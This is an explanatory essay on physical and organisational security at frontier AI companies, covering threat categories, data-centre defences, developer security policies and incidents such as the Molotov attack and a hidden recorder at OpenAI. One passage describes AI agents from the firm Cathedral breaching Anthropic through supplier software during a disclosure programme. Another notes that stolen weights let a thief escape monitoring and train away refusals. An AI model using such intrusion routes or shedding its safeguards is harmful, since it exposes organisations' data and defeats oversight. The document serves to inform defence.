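# Physical Security of AI Companies: What Guards, Walls and Secrecy Can and Cannot Protect

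## What has to be protected, and from whom

Physical security protects buildings, people and equipment with guards, fences, locks, checks on who comes through the door, and site design that keeps a fire or an explosion from stopping all the work. Banks, embassies and nuclear plants have long practised it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), now need it too. They depend on some of the largest computing sites in the world, on staff whose knowledge is highly valuable to rivals and foreign governments, and on chips that change hands many times before anyone switches them on.

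### Data centres, offices and the route the chips take

From outside, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse or a row of warehouses. It holds racks of specialised processors, usually Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a frontier model means splitting the arithmetic across tens of thousands of these chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Training therefore depends on the switches and fibre-optic cables between the racks as much as on the chips. A big site draws hundreds of megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city, usually through its own substation, with batteries and generators to cover interruptions. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which a cooling plant has to remove for as long as the chips run.

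Once a data centre is built, only a small number of technicians, guards and contractors work there. Many sites belong to hyperscalers, companies like Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres for themselves and their customers. A developer's most valuable file may therefore be stored in a building that another company owns and guards.

A developer's office is nearly the reverse, with hundreds or thousands of people and little computing hardware. It is often in the middle of a city, and visitors, caterers and job candidates come and go all day. An intruder there could pick up information from whiteboards, laptop screens and conversations.

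The chips pass through many companies before they reach an AI developer. Nvidia designs its processors, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Other firms supply the memory, package the chips, and assemble and test the servers, while freight companies and warehouses handle the goods in between. Each handover gives somebody a chance to steal a chip, send it to the wrong buyer or alter it. The developer owns few of these sites and can inspect few of them.

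### Five kinds of loss

A physical attack can deprive an AI company of its people, model weights, algorithmic insights, working capacity, or trust in its own hardware. These losses happen in such different ways that a measure that works well against one often does nothing against the others.

An attacker can injure or kill staff, frighten them into leaving, or threaten them into handing something over. Checks at the office entrance help during working hours, but staff also need protection after they go home. That means taking threats seriously early and, for the few best-known people, paying for guards who travel with them.

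Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they are the product of all the computing, data and research the developer paid for. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) at the time. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo explained that a thief with a private copy also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

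When someone steals a file by copying it, the company still has its own copy and may notice nothing. The defence is to keep few copies, let few people near them and limit how fast data can leave. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes a secret transfer a little easier to spot. Weights can also get out without a break-in. In 2024 a model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked when, according to the company's chief executive, an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer uploaded it to a public website.

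Algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, are much harder to lock up than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND work on weights to this know-how, and finds it scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in the paper's workshop thought that the transformer's attention mechanism, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Unlike stolen weights, which work at once, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers, but it can then improve every model they build. Guarding a server room does little to protect this kind of knowledge. The paper mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means giving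 each person only the knowledge their job requires. At the higher levels of protection, it also recommends soundproof rooms and screens that can't be read from the side.

Working capacity is the ability to keep training models and serving customers. A fire, flood, explosion or long power cut can end it without leaking any files, and the person responsible need not understand AI or come anywhere near the weights. The useful measures are distance between the buildings and the fence, strong construction, fire protection and, above all, a second site that can take over the work.

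The last loss, trust in the hardware, is the hardest to see. A server altered on its way to the data centre may run perfectly and still pass information to an outsider. A company that cannot rule this out can no longer trust its hardware, even if nobody tampered with it, and may have to inspect or scrap working equipment. Companies can protect themselves by tracking who held each device and when, and by using seals that show whether anyone has opened it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated hardware tampering in the supply chain as much harder for weak attackers than tampering with software, because it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long presence on site.

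Measures against one danger can sometimes make another harder to guard against. A spare copy of the weights at a second site lets the company keep serving customers if the first site burns, but it also gives thieves another target. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves reach sensitive data. Similarly, doors that keep intruders out must still let staff escape a fire.

The best-known research covers only some of the five losses in detail. RAND covered only theft, not integrity (whether anyone has altered the system) or availability (whether the system keeps working). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discussed those two only where they affect secrecy. Both works treat staff mainly as a route to the secrets. A company can therefore consult a detailed framework for protecting weights and insights, but it has to look elsewhere for guidance on the safety of its people, the survival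 of its buildings and much of the hardware question.

### The attackers

To compare attackers, RAND sorted operations by the people, time and money behind them into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. The names are only examples of who might fall into each. What defines the category is the resources, and the figures are rough upper limits:

- OC1, amateur attempts: one person with limited professional skill spends several days and up to $1,000, with no access to the organisation beforehand.
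- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, with hacking tools and infrastructure already in place.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider (someone with authorised access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure) makes up for less money and skill by starting on the inside.
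- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: a hundred specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations spend a year and up to $10 million, with legal cover and other help from a state.
- OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions: a thousand specialists, with methods years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion on one of the handful of targets that the most capable states want most.

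Each category includes the abilities of those below it, and RAND paired each with a security level meant to stop it, from SL1 to SL5. The same state can appear in both of the top two categories, OC4 and OC5. The most capable countries can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and Nevo compared OC4 to a country's regular army and OC5 to its special forces.

In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo explained why a disgruntled researcher is in the same category as a ransomware gang. He said that both get past the first line of defence, the gang through software flaws that nobody else has found and the researcher by working there, and that stopping either costs about the same. He also calculated how the risk of theft grows as more people are given access. Suppose a chief executive gives full access to 50 employees, each of whom is 98 per cent certain not to steal the weights. The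 chance that none of them steals is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over one in three, so a leak is more likely than not. The calculation assumes that the 50 decide independently, which colleagues may not, but it is still a good reason to give fewer people access.

The scale is quite reliable at the lower end, because companies see tens of thousands of such attacks every year. At the upper end, the experts RAND consulted disagreed widely. Some thought that ordinary good practice would stop even the best state operation, and others that nothing physically possible would. Nevo rejects both views, because states have broken into well-defended organisations but have also failed to get things they badly wanted. Opinion on physical measures tended to follow people's careers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether shielded and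 soundproof rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may simply be used to such rooms. But they have also seen cases that never became public, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had stayed secret, so their view deserves some weight.

The dollar figures are also out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 makes hacking ability far more widely available, even to people with no special expertise. In an earlier RAND experiment, AI tools had given participants no statistically significant help. A thousand dollars therefore buys more hacking than it did in 2024, though probably not much more help in getting past a guard. Researchers still use the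 five categories. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, cites them among the existing ways to classify adversaries.

The scale has a bigger limitation for physical security because it measures the capacity to steal. RAND's list of 38 attack routes includes armed break-in and military takeover, but as ways to reach the weights, and most of the analysis of states assumes a foreign power that wants to copy a file secretly. Somebody who only wants to hurt an employee or set a building on fire needs no stealth and hardly any skill. With an OC1 budget, that person can do damage that the most expensive hackers would never attempt. A state willing to bomb a data centre doesn't need a thousand specialists to break into the centre's network.

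### What a fence or a guard is for

Security planners usually describe a physical measure by the job it does. *Protecting your assets*, from Britain's protective security agency, the NPSA, lists deterring, detecting, delaying, mitigating and responding. *Protection, Detection, Response, and Recovery* (2023), from Canada's federal police, the RCMP, includes recovery. A common list has five jobs: deter, detect, delay, respond and recover. A floodlit fence may persuade someone not to try (deter). A sensor on the fence raises the alarm (detect), the fence's height slows the intruder (delay), guards arrive and stop the attempt (respond), and the company then repairs the damage and resumes work (recover).

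The jobs depend on each other, and timing is critical for the middle three. If a fence delays an intruder for two minutes but the guards need ten minutes to arrive after the alarm, the intruder has eight minutes alone inside. Unless something else slows the intruder down, the fence helps only by deterring people from trying. The company can build more barriers between the fence and whatever is worth taking, or station the guards closer. Posting a guard at every door is seldom affordable, which is the reason the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* gives for having barriers.

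The position of the sensor matters just as much. If the only alarm is on an inner door, the two minutes at the fence count for nothing, because they pass before anyone knows there is an intruder. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government research centre, says in a set of slides on protection systems that delay has to come after detection, and that delay before detection is merely deterrence.

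How much time the guards have depends on what the intruder wants. They can stop someone stealing a rack of servers as late as the exit gate, but they have to reach an arsonist before he starts the fire. Recovery varies even more. A company can rebuild a data hall or rent another one, but it cannot take back a file that a thief has already copied or bring back an employee who has been killed.

### Secrecy, hardening and resilience

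The five jobs draw on three broad strategies. Security through obscurity relies on the attacker not knowing something, such as where a site is or how its rooms are laid out. Hardening uses measures such as thicker walls, better locks and more guards to make an attack fail or require more resources, even when the attacker knows the target well. Resilience is the ability to keep working or recover after an attack has succeeded, for example by moving customers to another site within the hour. It greatly helps a company maintain working capacity but does nothing about stolen weights.

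Security specialists tend to distrust obscurity, and the classic statement of their reasons is Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, from January 1883. It set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

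The secrecy he had in mind was that of the tables, codebooks and machines, not of the key, which is the word or number that sets up the cipher for a particular group of correspondents. The key stays secret, and his third requirement is that people can remember it without notes and change it whenever they like. But an army has to hand out the tables, codebooks and machines to many officers, and any battle may leave a set with the enemy, even if every clerk is honest. He cited a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

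Kerckhoffs expected readers to object that no cipher could be unbreakable on such terms. He granted that mathematical certainty was impossible but insisted that a cipher could still be unbreakable in practice. He wanted the army to give up secret methods and adopt one that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

His principle allows secrets that are small and easy to replace. A door code qualifies because a company can change it in a minute, unlike the location of a data centre.

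## How AI data centres and offices are guarded today

Most AI data centres are commercial buildings with commercial guards. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have published similar descriptions of their physical security, in which people entering a site pass through a series of barriers and need a stronger reason to be there at each one. These descriptions cover the companies' data centres in general, not the AI sites specifically, and were written mainly to sell a service and reassure customers who will never see inside. They therefore show what a site should look like when its security works as intended.

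### From the fence to the disk shredder

Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* describes six layers of security, the first two of which are outdoors. Signs and a fence mark the property boundary. Behind them are a second fence that is hard to climb, a crash barrier for vehicles and thermal cameras with overlapping views, and guards patrol around the clock. The signs mostly deter intruders, the cameras detect them, the second fence and crash barrier delay them, and the patrols respond. These two layers should work well against vandals, thieves and protesters, the kind of people RAND puts in its lowest category, OC1. They do not protect against a drone or a failure of the power supply outside the fence.

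Microsoft describes its data centres as "nondescript buildings", a minor form of security through obscurity. This probably doesn't help much, because a plain exterior may hide the owner's name, but tall steel and concrete fences and all-night lighting make the buildings' purpose hard to hide.

At the gate, guards decide whom to let in. Entry rules are meant to catch impostors and overly curious contractors, whom a fence would not stop. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, employees and suppliers must apply in advance and give a business reason, according to AWS's *Perimeter Layer*. Security officers staff the gates, and supervisors watch both officers and visitors on camera. Each request must also name the part of the building the person needs, so someone who came to repair a pump can't enter the server room. The permission lapses after a set time, according to AWS's *Data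 Center Controls*, which also describes the area limits. Microsoft's visitors sign a non-disclosure agreement, get approval before the day and stay with an escort throughout. Their badges open no doors, and expire within 24 hours if someone takes one home.

A badge alone is weak evidence of who is holding it. In 2024 US prosecutors alleged that a Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets had a colleague scan his badge at an office entrance while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. An iris scan, which Google uses at its data centres, would have prevented this, as would the two checks, one of them biometric, that Microsoft requires. Neither would have stopped the alleged theft, because prosecutors said he had copied the files to a personal online account.

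Companies also have to end access promptly, since a person who leaves on bad terms still knows the building. AWS cancels an employee's access automatically when the personnel system records the departure. Microsoft does the same for people who leave or change jobs inside the company, and it checks every quarter whether everyone with access still needs it.

Google counts the control room, where staff respond to alarms, as a separate layer of security. When a door alarm goes off at a Microsoft site, the system brings up live video of that door, so the supervisor can check whether someone has broken in or just propped it open before sending anyone. AWS also runs operations centres around the world that support the guards on site. These descriptions leave out how long each barrier holds and how quickly the guards arrive, which are the figures that matter most for the timing problem. The companies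 have good reason not to publish them, but without them an outsider can't tell whether the guards would get there in time.

Few people reach the data hall, where the servers are. Google says only one per cent of its employees get to visit a data centre. At Microsoft's sites, everyone goes through full-body metal screening when they enter the hall and when they leave. Staff may bring in only approved devices, and cameras cover the front and back of every rack. AWS makes each person identify themselves to enter and use a badge to leave, and an alarm sounds if someone slips through behind a colleague.

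Screening on the way out matters more to an AI developer than screening on the way in, because frontier weights are hard to send over a network unnoticed but may fit on a pocket-sized drive. The equipment itself has also become worth stealing. Kleyman (2026), in *The New Front Line*, an article for the data-centre association AFCOM, notes that a standard server used to cost several thousand dollars, or tens of thousands fully configured. One of Nvidia's eight-GPU systems costs about half a million dollars.

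People authorised to be in the data hall are the hardest to guard against, so Google also puts controls on the racks and machines themselves. It removes or disables ports that someone could plug a device into, and it fully encloses some racks. Sensors send an alert when anyone opens an enclosure or inserts something. If the alerts together indicate a serious event, such as a rack door alarm and an opened machine, the systems can wipe sensitive data, disconnect the rack from the network and move its work to other machines.

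Google concludes that an attacker who gets physical access to a machine still can't extract any data, but it offers no test results to support this bold claim about its own equipment. The automatic response also suits ordinary cloud work better than AI training, because a website can move to another server quickly, while losing one rack may interrupt a whole training run. A false alarm then wastes a lot of computing time, which gives the operator a reason to make the system less sensitive.

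The last layer deals with disks that have failed or worn out. Google tracks every drive by barcode from purchase to destruction. Before an encrypted drive leaves its control, Google wipes it in several steps with two independent checks, and shreds on site any drive that fails them. AWS likewise keeps any device that held customer data under its own control until it has securely decommissioned it, according to AWS's *Data Layer*. These measures guard against a technician who steals a discarded drive or a recycling firm that resells one. They matter for AI companies because a long training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the unfinished model, and a discarded drive may hold part of one. Google also encrypts data before writing it to disk, so shredding is mostly a second line of defence.

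Outsiders check some of this security. External auditors examine AWS on more than 2,600 requirements a year. Depending on the certificate, they interview staff about the disposal of disks, watch camera footage, observe entrances and test the electronic locks. Microsoft uses internal and external auditors. These audits are much better evidence than a company's word. But auditors look for rules and proof that staff follow them, whereas the former special forces soldiers who have inspected AI infrastructure looked for ways to attack it.

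### When the developer is a tenant

A developer that rents computing power can encrypt its files and restrict its own staff's access, but the data centre's operator chooses the guards and the people who repair the cooling plant.

Google keeps some servers in data centres that other companies own, where it adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors. These work independently of the landlord's security, so a dishonest guard employed by the landlord would still have to get past them. To arrange this, a tenant needs a good deal of bargaining power and usually a separate area of the building. The largest AI developers probably have both, at least at sites that a landlord builds for them alone. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips by the hour has neither and must accept whatever security the provider supplies.

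Anthropic's 2024 policy on dangerous capabilities required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even on a partner's premises, where the safeguards might differ. Documenting a partner's safeguards is weaker than controlling them, but it does require the company to find out what they are.

### What the developers say about themselves

Google, Microsoft and Amazon describe physical security measures such as doors and cameras, while the AI developers more often publish the level of security they aim for. Readers need to distinguish between what a company has promised, what it says it has done, and what others have verified.

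Anthropic's promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. The older versions tied security to what a model could do. Anthropic explained in October 2024 that a model that reached certain capability thresholds would require an upgrade to the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required measures in place in time.

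The third version, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, loosened part of this. According to GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own roadmap and regular risk reports.

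The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, when the third version appeared, that the ASL-3 measures still apply to all of Anthropic's models. Security must now cover insider threats too, and Anthropic recommends that the industry reach RAND's SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That is a demanding standard for physical security, because guards who take orders from the chief executive are little use against the chief executive. A company would need doors and vaults that no single person, whatever their rank, can open or order opened.

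Anthropic also plans for outside checks of its documents. Its policy has rules for choosing external reviewers of the risk reports and for what they may see. Mowshowitz quotes the company as promising only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. A reviewer of a risk report may learn a lot about how the company reasons without learning whether its buildings are secure.

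A company's figures about its own work can be hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had repaired that many problems in its internal systems. The total shows effort, but nobody can tell from it how secure Anthropic is without also knowing how serious the problems were and how many remain.

The Financial Times gave the most concrete account of OpenAI's office security in July 2025. It reported that the company had introduced fingerprint scans for some office areas, moved proprietary technology to computers without an internet connection, and increased physical security at its data centres. It also reported that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff in shared office space could discuss the project only with colleagues who had been cleared for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues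 recommend this kind of compartmentalisation, which protects know-how in a way that a fingerprint scanner can't. The newspaper's account included no outside test of whether staff followed the rules.

Google DeepMind took an approach closer to Anthropic's. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities and aligned the levels with RAND's. The company attached much the same condition as Anthropic later did, arguing that one developer's security is worth far less to society if the others don't match it. This argument has some merit, since a thief who can't get one company's weights may settle for a rival's that are nearly as good. But a company that would rather not pay for security before its rivals do can also use it to justify waiting.

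Developers don't announce which RAND security level they have reached. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 available to American developers. In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were at about the end of SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She said a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, where none of the data centre's security layers can protect them.

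Her figures are a year and a half old, and companies have had time to improve. If she was about right, most developers at the time could stop a capable professional but were not reliably safe from a criminal gang or a determined insider. SL4, the level that Anthropic recommends for the industry, is meant to protect against state-backed attackers.

### Why practice is uneven

Operators of AI data centres mostly work from general information security standards, which don't fit very well. Banks and nuclear plants, by contrast, have regulators and long-established rules written for their kind of building. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. These standards included several from NIST, the American standards institute,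 as well as the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a common kind of audit for service companies. The foundation concluded that the standards had proved effective in the environments they were written for, but were not designed for AI training.

Its most basic complaint is that the standards do not name model weights, checkpoints or training runs as things to protect. A landlord can therefore lock its doors, shred its disks and pass every audit without anyone asking where the checkpoints are and who can copy them. A rule like Amazon's on customer data does cover a customer's weights, along with everything else on the disk, but it treats the product of a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars much like an old customer database. It also does not cover sabotage of a training run, in which an attacker may damage a model without taking anything.

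Some other gaps come from the equipment itself. Ordinary network security monitors traffic entering and leaving a building. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between the chips inside, on connections that lack the usual inspection points and at speeds that may make standard monitoring impractical. An intruder already in the hall, or in control of a device there, faces fewer checks than the perimeter would suggest. The foundation adds that the standards rarely call for enough protection against signals that equipment emits, except at classified sites.

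In the foundation's view, operators must either treat an AI site like any other data centre or improvise. Neither approach makes security very consistent from site to site. A developer that wants more than the general standards require has to negotiate for it with the landlord, and another developer in a similar building may have asked for something else, or for nothing. The foundation proposes adding AI-specific requirements to an existing NIST standard, which should be faster than writing a new one. However, it analysed only sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and it expects rented and shared sites to be more complicated.

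Operators have noticed that the threat is changing. In AFCOM's 2026 survey of the data-centre industry, 61 per cent of respondents ranked human threats, from inside or outside the organisation, among their top concerns, compared with 58 per cent for ransomware. According to Kleyman, human threats topped the list for the first time in ten years. He also reports that 84 per cent had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months. The most common changes were more comprehensive surveillance, stricter vetting of suppliers and contractors, and tighter perimeters and access controls.

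The 84 per cent figure, which shows most of the industry changing its requirements within two years, is more telling than the three-point lead for "human threats", although a change could be as small as one extra camera. The lead is small, and the category could include anyone from a careless electrician to a foreign spy. The respondents run data centres of every kind, and 74 per cent were still only planning to deploy AI-capable systems, so the survey can't show how well frontier developers guard their sites.

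### In through the business software

In October 2026 a company called Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal information without going near any of its buildings. Cathedral, which four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded only months before, sells AI security tools. It was testing Anthropic's systems under a programme that invites outsiders to look for and report weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Cathedral's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got in through software that other firms supply for sales, personnel and administration. The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack chat messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

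The fullest account of the dispute that followed is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), in which the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) summarises reporting by the Washington Post. Cathedral presented the intrusion as a warning to American companies, arguing that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. It said it had accessed as little data as possible.

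Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its significance. The company said Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then reached only limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with the models, source code or weights. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral’s activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson said, as quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic cut off the access the same day and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed the repairs. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

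Both companies have something to sell, but their accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. They agree on how Cathedral got in and largely on what it reached. The days of failed attempts and the success in 12 hours can both be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the suppliers' software. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that every company with connected outside software has, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

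If Anthropic is right that the weights were out of reach, its most valuable file was safe. Its algorithmic insights are more exposed, because people discuss them in meetings and on Slack. A soundproof room stops people in the corridor from overhearing a meeting, but if someone stores the transcript in a supplier's software, a person on another continent may be able to read it.

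## OpenAI's offices: outside attackers and an accused insider

Between November 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI faced a reported threat against its staff, a fire attack on its chief executive's home that continued at its headquarters, and a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. The first two involved outsiders who apparently wanted to hurt people rather than steal model weights. In the third, prosecutors accuse one of the company's engineers. The two men facing charges have pleaded not guilty, and most of what the public knows about their actions is still allegation.

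### The lockdown of November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in its San Francisco offices to stay inside. WIRED reported that an internal Slack message named a man from Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligent AI. According to the message, he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been at the company's offices before. Shortly before 11 that morning, police had received an emergency call about a man making threats near the offices. A police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons and meant to go to other OpenAI sites too.

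The company circulated three pictures of the man. It told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no indication of an active threat but precautions would continue.

Stop AI had already told the police about its concerns and notified security at the major American developers. In a public statement, the group said that earlier in the week the man had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to money. He had also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared that he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI kept him away from the money and expelled him. Members who met him later on the day of the assault did not think he was an immediate danger. On the Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty, and they worried that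 he might harm himself or somebody else. The group said it knew of no specific threat.

People who knew the man therefore detected the danger well before a camera or a guard at the door could have. There is no report that he came to the offices that day, but if he had, the doors and the order to stay inside would have slowed him down. OpenAI's security team and the police responded.

Nobody can tell whether the lockdown prevented anything. It caused an afternoon of disruption and worry, which seems justified given what the police had heard, but if a company locked down after every angry message, staff would soon ignore the order. The episode also gives security teams a reason to stay on speaking terms with protesters, because a group that expects its warning to be used against it may not give one. Police had arrested demonstrators in February 2025 for locking the front doors of an OpenAI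 office, and a company could easily have treated such groups only as a nuisance after that.

### The attacks of April 2026

At 4:12 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and escaped on foot, according to the police timeline in Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The Associated Press account in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) says the device landed on top of a metal gate and started a small fire. Prosecutors say the man was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had written about AI as a danger to humanity.

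Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, Moreno-Gama was three miles away at OpenAI's headquarters, hitting the glass doors with a chair. The building's security staff approached him and told investigators he said he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt at either place.

At the house, cameras recorded the attack, and the gate kept the fire away from the building. The district attorney charged Moreno-Gama with trying to kill both Altman and a security guard, so a guard was there too. Neither the gate nor the guard stopped the attacker from leaving. Someone who throws a device over or onto a gate doesn't have to get through it, and only seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the fire, so no guard force can reliably respond in time. Distance between the gate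 and the house, and materials that don't burn easily, give better protection.

Guards at the headquarters had more time to respond. The doors delayed the attacker, the guards confronted him, and the police came after a call about a man threatening to burn down a building. Security planners hope for this sequence, but the attacker made it easier by hitting the doors with a chair and announcing his intentions. A quieter attacker would have given the guards less warning. Glass doors are a modest barrier, and they were enough here because guards were close by.

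The attack on the house was a warning to the office. A company with separate security teams for its executives and its buildings can lose most of an hour while the executives' team deals with the police. A prearranged phone call between the teams takes little effort and would let the office lock its doors and alert its guards.

The case is still unresolved, despite the video. Moreno-Gama faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, that carry 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over the device and the damage. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported from a hearing on 8 July that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment,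 but the defence was not seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

If the defence is right about the psychosis, deterrence had little chance of working, because signs, cameras and long prison sentences influence only people who weigh up the consequences. A gate also obstructs people who don't.

PauseAI, a separate campaign group that insists on legal and peaceful protest, had less evidence of danger than Stop AI had in November. It said Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum about two years before and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, and the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". That was hardly enough for a moderator to take to the police. Stop AI knew that a man had assaulted someone and had told his colleagues he renounced nonviolence, and most future attackers won't give anyone so much evidence.

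### Homes, commutes and logos

Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying a list of the names and addresses of apparent board members and chief executives of AI companies, and of investors, when police arrested him, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). Two days after the fire, someone shot at Altman's home. Police arrested two people and treated the shooting as a separate incident.

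One team of guards can protect everyone in an office because it has only a few entrances, but every home would need its own guards. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time guards. A company with 2,000 employees would need over 8,000 guards to cover every home, and employees would still be unguarded on the train, the school run or the walk to lunch. Companies therefore guard a handful of executives, and everyone else depends on the police, ordinary locks and somebody noticing a threat early enough.

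Hiding badges and logos is easy and sensible, but it helps only against a stranger who would attack anyone from OpenAI and has to pick a target out of a crowd. It does nothing against someone who knows an employee's face, has followed them before or has their address. The man in the November case had already been to the offices, so he could also have waited near the door and watched who came out. The precaution is worth taking for an afternoon while the police look for someone, but it is no use as a long-term plan.

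Hours after the attack, Altman did nearly the opposite of hiding and published a photograph of his husband and their small child. He said the family normally tried to be private, but he hoped the picture would dissuade the next attacker. The people who fired the shots two days later may never have seen it, so the shooting doesn't prove that publishing it was a mistake. But few employees would want to protect their families this way, and a company can't ask them to.

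### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a small recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room. The company reported it to the FBI. On 9 October, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company fired him the same day. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications.

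Alfozan was an employee, so his badge let him into the building, as it did every working day. Each layer of an entrance system checks whether a person is allowed to be there, and employees are. No alarm sounds, so nobody responds, and it makes no difference how long the door could have withstood a break-in.

But the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) says that, according to the criminal complaint, the employee had no authority to enter the conference room, though office cameras showed him near it about half a dozen times in September. If that is true, either the door did not enforce the restriction or he got round it. So the case doesn't show that inner doors are useless. If everyone who gets past reception can go almost anywhere, the office has only one layer of security.

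The room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI then installed one, and the complaint says it filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. The company also says it used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to the employee who had planted it a few days earlier. The investigation was quick and apparently effective, but as protection it may have come late. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, and that dozens of them were recordings of people talking at OpenAI, in meetings or elsewhere, over the course of September. If both accounts are right, most of those recordings must have been made before the discovered device was planted, and the company missed weeks of recording. The complaint also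 mentions a second recording device, in a bag he had left in another room.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in a meeting room would instead pick up plans, results and explanations, and prosecutors say many of the recordings include discussions of what may be trade secrets.

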